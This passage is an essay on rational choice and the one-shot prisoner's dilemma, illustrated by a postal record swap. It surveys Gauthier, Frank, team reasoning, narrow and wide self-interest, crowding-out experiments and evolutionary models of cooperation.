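The other objection, which Binmore shares with many defenders of the standard theory, is that a maximiser would still defect when the time came to act, even if everyone could read everyone's disposition. Once my partner has judged me trustworthy and decided to send, I get 3 by sending and 4 by keeping. I already have the benefit of looking trustworthy, and sending adds nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks, about such strategies, why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention that it would be better to ignore.

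Gauthier answers that a rational disposition makes the resulting act rational, but this doesn't seem true in general. Thieves may avoid a collector who would burn a valuable collection rather than surrender it, so it could be rational to become such a person. If a thief turns up anyway, burning the collection is still a terrible choice. The disposition was worth having because of its effect on other people, and once that effect has failed or is complete, it gives the collector no new reason to act.

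Gauthier could reply that someone who reconsiders at the last moment never had the disposition. That is fair, but it means that a real disposition has to remove the collector's option of keeping the record. The collector is then like a player who has submitted a program that others can read, and we need to explain what prevents the collector from overriding the disposition.

Even if dispositions do bind people, constrained maximisation may not be the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with other dispositions that the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs to follow. In the swap, a constrained maximiser cooperates with an unconditional sender, someone who always cooperates, and gets 3. A "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only if the other would otherwise defect, so it exploits the unconditional sender and gets 4. The two do equally well against each other, against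 their own kind and against people who always keep. Someone who chooses a disposition for its payoff should therefore prefer reciprocal cooperation wherever there are unconditional senders to exploit.

Gauthier later stopped trying to defend cooperation as a way of maximising. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, his more recent essays argue that the orthodox theory is mistaken and should be replaced by one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the abstract of *A Society of Individuals* (2016), Gauthier accepts that maximising sometimes conflicts with achieving Pareto-optimality, and chooses Pareto-optimality.

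But Pareto-optimality alone doesn't single out mutual sending. If one collector sends and the other keeps, their payoffs of −1 and 4 are also Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps the sender hurts the keeper. This standard excludes only mutual keeping, so Gauthier also needs a principle for sharing the gains fairly.

The earlier theory makes premise 3 false, because my partner's action depends on the same disposition that determines my own action. A one-period maximiser could accept the reasons for adopting such a disposition but would not act on it if still free to choose. The later theory keeps all five premises but rejects the assumption that a rational player maximises, so a one-period maximiser cannot accept it.

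### Choosing to have a conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asks what a selfish person would choose to want. He gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but in situations that require trust, you benefit if others know that you blush when you lie. More generally, people can gain from tastes that bind them to actions that will later seem unattractive.

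Suppose a collector could acquire a conscience that made keeping their own record after receiving the other's feel as bad as losing 2. This would change the collector's choice in the same way as the fine of 2 that turned the swap into a stag hunt, but nobody would have to collect a fine. The collector would do better to send if the other collector sent, but would still do better to keep if the other kept.

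This avoids the main difficulty in Gauthier's argument, because a person with a conscience prefers to send when it is time to choose and doesn't have to act against their preferences. Two collectors who can see each other's consciences, and who each expect the other to send, get 3 each, while a collector without a conscience gets 0 from them. *Homo oeconomicus* would therefore choose to have a conscience for purely selfish reasons, provided it couldn't be faked.

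If people can sometimes fake a conscience, the calculation is the same as for constrained maximisers. Checking also takes effort. A collector with a conscience who sends to everyone loses 1 on each partner without one, so a reliable check that takes effort worth k is worthwhile only if the share of such partners is above k. With k = 0.1, people stop checking once more than 90% of the population has a conscience. People without one then do better, which suggests that some of them will survive in a population where most people have one.

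Binmore rejects Frank's proposal along with Gauthier's because both require players to see each other's dispositions. Frank's proposal also has a practical problem, since few people can quickly make themselves feel guilty by choice. His argument may better explain why upbringing or evolution would produce a conscience than why a particular maximiser would acquire one.

Frank's proposal makes premise 1 false at the time of the swap, because the collector then cares about something besides the four payoffs. A one-period maximiser could accept the proposal beforehand if the conscience worked immediately and others could see it. Afterwards, they would still maximise but would no longer be purely self-regarding.

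### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden describe team reasoners, who ask "What should we do?" instead of the maximiser's question, "What should I do, given what the other will probably do?" A team reasoner finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and does their own part in it. In the swap, the best combination is for both to send, for a total of 6, so a team reasoner sends.

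Team reasoning is most convincing in games where ordinary reasoning gives no clear answer. Suppose two collectors want to meet and can each go to one of two fairs. Meeting at the large fair is worth 3 to each, meeting at the small one is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. A maximiser should go to the large fair, the seemingly obvious choice, only if the other collector is at least 25% likely to go there, and the other has the same problem. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, argues that maximising expected utility becomes problematic in this way when people control only part of the outcome. Caring about each other doesn't help, because it would only double both payoffs. A team reasoner sees that the large fair is best for both of them and goes.

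In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary reasoning already gives a clear answer. Keeping is better whatever the partner does, so a maximiser doesn't need to predict the partner's choice. Team reasoning has to override that answer, which is much harder to justify than filling a gap in ordinary reasoning.

Team reasoners also have to decide what to do if the partner might not be one. Bacharach's version lets them take this into account when they choose a plan for the group. Suppose each collector is a team reasoner with probability w and otherwise keeps. If the aim is the highest total payoff, team reasoners in the swap should send however small w is, because each parcel costs 1 and produces 4. If S were −6 instead of −1, the expected total from telling team reasoners to send would be

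6w² − 2 × 2w(1 − w) = 10w² − 4w,

which is positive only if w is above 0.4. Sugden places more weight on assurance. In his version, people have a reason to do their part only if they can be confident that the others are reasoning in the same way.

The most common objection is that this changes who is choosing. In the dilemma, two people each control one action. A team controls both, so it effectively faces a one-person decision between four outcomes, and nobody disputes that it should pick mutual sending. That still leaves each player without a reason to do their part when they could get 4 instead of 3. Bacharach's answer is largely psychological. He argues that people sometimes see themselves as members of a group, and when they do, they don't ask what they would gain individually.

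Some evidence suggests that how people see a game affects how they play it, but this evidence has other explanations. Binmore quotes the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma, a people in East Africa. Her research assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the custom of collecting contributions for village projects such as schools. The villagers may have been asking what "we" should do. Binmore thinks they were following a habit learned in a repeated game, since people who don't contribute to a real harambee are punished.

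He also cites two independent surveys of public goods experiments, in which about 90% of subjects eventually contributed nothing. That fits the idea that people gradually abandon a habit unsuited to the laboratory. But team reasoners who need assurance would also stop contributing once they had met enough free riders, so the decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Team reasoning conflicts with premise 1 because it ranks outcomes by their value to the group. It also drops the assumption that each player chooses an action while taking the other's as given, so it goes further than altruism, which changes what a person wants but keeps that assumption. A one-period maximiser will keep the record even if they agree that mutual sending is best for the pair. Such a player would have a reason to become a team reasoner only if partners could detect this before deciding whether to send.

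## Narrow and wide versions of homo oeconomicus and what the assumption contributes

A collector with a conscience and a collector who reasons as part of a team both care about something besides their own four payoffs. Some economists would still call the collector with a conscience a *homo oeconomicus*. Others use the name for a narrower model, which doesn't fit this collector because premise 1 is false.

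### What each version assumes

Opp (1999), in *Contending Conceptions of the Theory of Rational Action*, distinguishes a narrow version of the theory, which restricts the preferences and constraints that an explanation may use, from a wide version without those restrictions, which can include altruism, norms and social sanctions. In the postal swap, a narrow maximiser counts only the records and the postage, while a wide maximiser may also enjoy the partner's pleasure or dislike breaking a custom.

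Kirchgässner (2014), in *On Self-Interest and Greed*, begins with a basic model in which people choose the action they believe will best achieve their goals. The goals can be anything, and the beliefs can be wrong. Self-interest is a further assumption that economists usually add. It means that people wish each other neither good nor harm. The economist Philip Wicksteed called this attitude "non-tuism" in 1910, from the Latin for "you". A trader may care about family or country and still be indifferent to the other party's welfare.

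Non-tuism describes what the dilemma requires better than selfishness does. Suppose the two collectors are unpaid volunteers for different museums, and each cares only about their own museum. The payoffs are still 4, 3, 0 and −1, so both keep their records, although neither gains anything personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can end up in this position whether or not their goals are selfish.

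Premise 1 therefore fails only if a player cares about the other's payoff or about something else that the four numbers leave out. A wide theorist can put these concerns into the numbers. For a collector who gives the partner's payoff half the weight of their own (α = ½), the result is as follows:

| Outcome for the collector | Narrow payoff | Wide payoff, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps, partner sends | 4 | 3.5 |
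| Both send | 3 | 4.5 |
| Both keep | 0 | 0 |
| Sends, partner keeps | −1 | 1 |

Sending is now the dominant choice. The swap is a prisoner's dilemma in narrow payoffs but not in this collector's wide ones. If the payoffs include everything a player cares about, premise 1 cannot be false, but we can no longer tell from the postage and the value of a record which game two people are playing.

### Sen's objection

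The economist Amartya Sen thought that adding more motives to a single utility function was not enough. His *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy, where another person's welfare affects my own, from commitment, where I do what I think is right even though I expect another option would leave me better off.

A collector who sends their record because they share the partner's pleasure acts from sympathy, which α can represent. Another collector may take no pleasure in the partner's record and expect to be happier keeping their own, but send it because they promised to. A wide theorist could give promise-keeping a value of 2 and say that this collector also chose the highest payoff. That would describe the choice correctly but obscure the fact that sending was a sacrifice.

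Sen complains that economists expect one preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think they should do, and describe what they actually do. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen proposes that people also have "metarankings", or rankings of their possible rankings. For example, a collector might prefer keeping to sending, but think it would be better to act on a ranking that puts mutual sending first.

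Sympathy affects the argument for defection by changing the payoffs, which the collector still maximises. A committed collector may have exactly the payoffs of the postal swap and still send, so in that case it is a mistake to assume that the collector maximises their payoff.

### Whether the wide version can explain anything

Kirchgässner accepts that people have motives other than self-interest but warns against adding them too freely. For example, many citizens vote although one vote almost never matters. We could explain this by saying that not voting has a "psychic cost", because people feel bad when they violate a duty they have accepted. That may well be true, but we could explain any behaviour by assuming a suitable psychic cost, and a theory that rules nothing out has no empirical content. If one collector sends and another keeps, we can always say that the first would have felt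 at least 1 worse after keeping and the second would not.

Opp rejects this objection and four other arguments for the narrow version: that nobody can measure preferences and beliefs, that the wide version makes prediction difficult, that narrow assumptions are sufficient, and that economists can restrict the narrow version to situations where it works. Opp still defends a wide version in *Rational Choice Theory and Methodological Individualism* (2020). The objection is strongest when the only evidence for a motive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If researchers specify the motive in advance, the explanation can turn out to be wrong.

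Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, test several motives in this way. In two of their games, T is 7, P is 2 and S is 1. Mutual cooperation pays each player 4 in one game, while in the other it pays one player 4 and the other 6. Consider the player who gets 4 in both games and expects the partner to cooperate. Let x be this player's payoff, y the partner's payoff and w the weight placed on the motive. Their formulas imply that the player should cooperate if w is above the following values:

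| Motive | What the player maximises | Partner gets 4 | Partner gets 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High total payoff | x + wy | 1 | 0.60 |
| Equal payoffs | (1 − w)x − w × (gap between x and y) | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| High payoff for whoever gets less | (1 − w)x + w × (smaller of x and y) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raising the partner's payoff to 6 should increase cooperation among people who care about the total, reduce it among people who dislike inequality, and make no difference to people who care about whoever gets less. In the experiment, players in this position cooperated significantly less when the partner would get 6, as dislike of inequality predicts. The other two wide models made the wrong prediction, so the wide version can be wrong.

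However, the players who stood to gain more from unequal cooperation behaved as if they cared about the total payoff. A theorist who can choose a different motive for each role after seeing the results regains much of the freedom Kirchgässner warns about.

Binmore sets a stricter test, that a utility function is worth having only if it predicts what people will do in new situations, because anyone can find one that fits consistent behaviour. He knows of no case where one has passed. In his own experiments with two-stage bargaining games, no preferences over the two players' monetary payoffs could fit the data. Schneider and Shields compare choices made without feedback between games, so we can't tell from their results whether the same motive would still predict behaviour once people had gained experience.

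### Revealed preferences and monetary payoffs

Binmore favours a very wide reading, in which payoffs contain no psychology at all. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes his account at length. In it, we first ask what a player would do if they knew the other was going to cooperate. If they would defect, we make T larger than R. We then ask what they would do if they knew the other was going to defect, and if they would defect again, we make P larger than S. Binmore says it is "nonsense" to explain the choice by the larger number, because we picked that number to represent the choice.

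On this reading, a consistent player in a prisoner's dilemma must defect. If a collector sends, we have written down the wrong payoffs, and the collector was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Decades of argument about whether to cooperate would then rest on a misunderstanding of what the payoffs mean.

Lehtinen agrees that players should defect, and that cooperation shows something is missing from the payoffs. But he argues that choices in a game cannot define the payoffs of that game. Two collectors in a real prisoner's dilemma both keep their records, so we observe only mutual keeping. Neither can choose between mutual sending and mutual keeping, so their behaviour doesn't reveal that R is greater than P.

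Binmore asks what a player would do if they knew the other's choice, but that is a different situation, in which only one person has a decision to make. Lehtinen points out that if such questions are allowed, we could equally well ask the players to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they would choose cooperation. He prefers to treat payoffs as representing preferences the players already have. Defection then follows from its dominance, not from how we defined the payoffs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman likewise argues that preferences explain choices only in combination with beliefs, so choices alone cannot define preferences.

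If payoffs include every motive, observing cooperation cannot refute the prediction of defection. Experimenters avoid this problem by defining payoffs as money. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) state in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that their payoffs are material and that they make no claim about how these relate to utility. In *Testing Game Theory* (2004), the economist Jörgen Weibull calls the rules and material consequences a "game protocol", which becomes a game only when we add the players' preferences. An experiment with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can test whether people are narrow maximisers.

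Researchers could also test the wide version by asking people to rank the four outcomes before they play. But a collector may value a partner's parcel more if the partner chose to send it than if a computer allocated it. The ranking would then depend on how an outcome comes about, which a list of monetary results leaves out. The philosopher Francesco Guala has argued that, for this reason, reciprocity makes it hard to measure preferences separately from the game.

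### What the narrow assumption isolates

Biely and colleagues say their model of changing links is based on "a quite strict interpretation" of *homo oeconomicus*, so neither imitation nor altruism can explain the agents' cooperation. But only the exclusion of altruism depends on the narrow version. A maximiser in the wide sense also wouldn't copy a neighbour with a higher payoff unless doing so served one of their own goals.

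The assumption also makes it easier to see which option or rule produces the cooperation. Narrow one-period maximisers never cooperate in the basic swap, so if they start cooperating after we add an option or rule, that addition must be the cause. In the linking model, the cause is the rule that reserves new links for cooperators. Collectors with α = ½ would send with or without the rule, so we could learn nothing about it from them. The narrow assumption is useful here even if it describes nobody, as long as we don't mistake the rule for something the agents chose.

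But we can't infer from narrow agents how much an option would change the behaviour of real people. Suppose collectors give their partners' payoffs a weight of 0.2. This is less than the quarter they would need to send without any further incentive, but it makes the incentives much more effective:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of keeping, per partner | 1 | 0.2 |
| Smallest promised payment that makes sending worthwhile | 1 | 0.25 |
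| Cooperative partners at which keeping becomes as good as sending, with six new links on offer | 18 | 108 |

With a promised payment of 0.5, these slightly generous collectors would send, while narrow maximisers would keep. A study of narrow maximisers alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the payment is useless. If incentives weaken people's other motives, such a study could also overstate the effect of incentives.

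### Designing rules for knaves

David Hume thought that when designing a system of government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He did not think everyone was a knave, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the idea in their work on constitutions. A few people who exploit a badly designed rule can do a lot of harm, so it is prudent to choose rules that would work even if everyone were self-interested.

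Kirchgässner uses the example of family law. A couple who care about each other hardly need legal rules for dividing their property, but the rules must still protect the weaker partner and the children after the marriage has broken down. Binmore applies the argument to tax. He quotes an American tax commissioner on why the share of the public who thought cheating was acceptable had risen from 11% to 17% in five years. The commissioner said that honest taxpayers see others cheating and eventually "feel like chumps". If so, one cheat can do more damage than the loss of their own tax.

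Malice is a worse case than narrow self-interest. Kirchgässner notes that divorcing partners may hate each other, and that a designer may have to assume malice. Suppose a collector counts half of the partner's gain as a loss (α = −½). By sending the parcel, this collector loses 3, which is 1 for the parcel and 2 for the partner's gain of 4. A fine of 2 for keeping the parcel would be enough to make a selfish collector send it, but the spiteful one would keep it and pay the fine.

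A more common objection is that rules designed for knaves can make people behave more like knaves. Bruno Frey made this argument in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), and Samuel Bowles developed it in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008). Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility there. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when they were offered compensation.

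Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the effect of a fine in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres roughly doubled and stayed at the higher level after the centres abolished the fine in week 17. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

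The parents may have felt less guilty once they were paying for the extra time. But they may also have learned from such a small fine that nothing worse would happen to them, in which case even purely selfish parents would have come later. The experiment shows that a small penalty can backfire but doesn't establish why.

The collector whose conscience makes keeping a record feel as bad as losing 2 illustrates when this would matter. If the partner sends, this collector gets 3 by sending and 4 − 2 = 2 by keeping. If a fine of 0.5 replaces the guilt, keeping yields 3.5 and the collector stops sending. With a fine of 1.5, keeping would yield only 2.5, so the collector would still send, even without the guilt.

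Crowding out is therefore less of a threat when the penalty alone is large enough to deter knaves. It is more dangerous when enforcement is weak. If the collector expects to pay the fine of 1.5 only half the time, the expected fine is 0.75, less than the 1 gained by keeping. Crowding out also matters for behaviour that the rule doesn't cover, such as how carefully the collector packs the record. The cautious approach is to assume that people are knaves when checking whether a penalty is large enough, but not to assume that they all already are when predicting its effects.

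### How people play a single game

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, had 40 students at the University of Iowa play 20 one-shot games each. The payoffs were T = 1,000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0 points, and more points meant a better chance of winning $1. Players never met the same partner twice, and the order of the pairings prevented a player's actions from affecting how later partners behaved. Players cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten games and 22% in the last ten.

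In those last ten games, 14 of the 40 players never cooperated, and only one always did. Cooper and colleagues classify the five players (12.5%) who cooperated more than half the time as altruists. They suggest that most altruists get a "warm glow" from cooperating that offsets greed (200 points here) but not fear (350 points). Such people cooperate only if they think their partner is fairly likely to cooperate too.

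Cooper and colleagues treat cooperation by the remaining players as mistakes. That stretches the meaning of "mistake", since nine of these supposed egoists cooperated in three games out of ten. Their model of altruists and error-prone egoists does predict the overall results well. It predicts that both players will defect in 60.6% of pairs, and 62% did. But people who were uncertain or had mixed motives could have produced similar results.

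Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for cooperation in the single-choice games studied by Charness and colleagues, where cooperation rose with the reward for mutual cooperation. Participants with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. If people cooperated mainly because they hadn't worked out that defection was dominant, we would expect those with higher skills to cooperate less.

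Gächter and colleagues ran a larger study with eight different games. R was always 500, but they varied the other payoffs separately. Before each decision, participants had to answer eight questions correctly about how the choices would affect both players' earnings. In one experiment, students and online workers played all eight games, with no feedback until the end. In another, 1,609 online workers each played just one. Averaging the rates that Gächter and colleagues report for each game gives the following results:

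| Participants | Cooperation when P = 200 | Cooperation when P = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Students, eight games each | 42% | 32% |
| Online workers, eight games each | 52% | 46% |
| Online workers, one game each | 59% | 52% |

Gächter and colleagues found only one consistent effect of the payoffs, which was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection. A larger temptation reduced cooperation among participants who played several games, but had no significant effect on those who played one. A larger loss from being exploited made no significant difference in either experiment. The narrow model predicts no cooperation in any of these games, so it can't explain why the cooperation rate would depend on the payoff from mutual defection.

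Among those who played all eight games, 25% of students and 17% of online workers always defected, while 8% and 13% always cooperated. Even the consistent defectors need not be narrow maximisers, since some might have cooperated if they had been more optimistic about their partners. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2014), by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, used several kinds of games to look for people who were selfish throughout. Of 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs, 31 (7%) always kept all the money for themselves. They tended to have high IQs and to deliberate over decisions. Another 39 were nearly as selfish but seemed to act more on impulse.

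These percentages depend on the situation. Kirchgässner notes that experimenters usually give people money and then watch whether they share it. In an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, people first had to earn the money they could share with a stranger. Kirchgässner reports that in some versions only 3% to 5% gave any of it away.

Experience also matters. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of people cooperate in their first prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks looking for the utility function that beginners are maximising is a waste of time, because they may only be following habits. Cooper and colleagues observed a decline in cooperation, which supports him to some extent, although players still cooperated more than a fifth of the time after ten games. Experiments without feedback cannot settle the question because they give people little opportunity to learn.

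### Why the data don't refute the proof

These experiments refute the claim that everyone is a narrow maximiser, but not the argument for defection, which applies only to players who meet its premises. Similarly, if the angles of a large triangle on a globe add up to more than 180 degrees, that shows the surface is curved, not that Euclid's theorem is false.

The same applies to results in which one-period maximisers cooperate, such as the result for the one-period linking game. People also cooperate for other reasons, which doesn't make that result false but does mean that cooperation in an experiment wouldn't by itself confirm it.

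The data still matter for deciding where to apply these results. If only 7% of people were consistently selfish, a mechanism that worked for narrow maximisers might be unnecessarily strict in a small group of friends but could still be essential in a large market, where each selfish person could exploit many partners.

### Which preferences evolve

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) examines how unselfish people could survive evolution if selfish people earn more in every single game. In the model, people inherit their preferences, choose the best action according to them, and have more descendants if their material payoffs are higher. They can't see each other's preferences, so having a conscience can't attract better partners. But they may meet others who have inherited the same preferences more often than they would by chance.

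Alger and Weibull find that selection favours a mixture of self-interest and a concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike. A person of this kind evaluates an action x against a partner's action y as

(1 − κ) × (payoff from x against y) + κ × (payoff from x against x).

The person gives weight κ (kappa) to the second concern. A narrow maximiser has κ = 0. In the postal swap, if the partner sends, sending is worth 3 and keeping is worth 4(1 − κ). If the partner keeps, sending is worth −(1 − κ) + 3κ = 4κ − 1 and keeping is worth 0. In both cases, sending is better if κ is above 1/4.

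Under fairly general conditions, the value of κ that evolution favours equals Bergstrom's index of assortativity. This agrees with Bergstrom's result that senders in the swap earn more than keepers only if the index is above 1/4. With random matching the index is 0, so evolution favours selfishness. Between siblings who each inherit their preferences from a randomly chosen parent, the index is 1/2, so senders earn more.

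In the swap, an altruist who puts a weight of more than a quarter on the partner's payoff would also send, but altruism differs from the preference described by κ. For example, the collectors want to meet at one of two fairs, and meeting is worth 3 to each of them at the large fair and 1 at the small one. If the partner is going to the small fair, an altruist goes there too, because missing each other benefits nobody. A person with κ above 1/3 goes to the large fair, even though the two will miss each other, because it would be better if everyone went there.

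Like any matching by type, this gives a narrow maximiser no reason to cooperate. Selection instead changes the kind of people in the population, so premise 1 is no longer true of them.

It may also help explain why people cooperate with strangers in laboratory experiments, where matching is random. Binmore suggests that our willingness to make small sacrifices for strangers goes back to hunter-gatherer groups in which nearly everyone was related. If group members were typically as closely related as first cousins, the index would be about 1/8. People with κ = 1/8 would help whenever the benefit was more than eight times the cost, but they would keep their records in the postal swap, where the benefit is only four times the cost.
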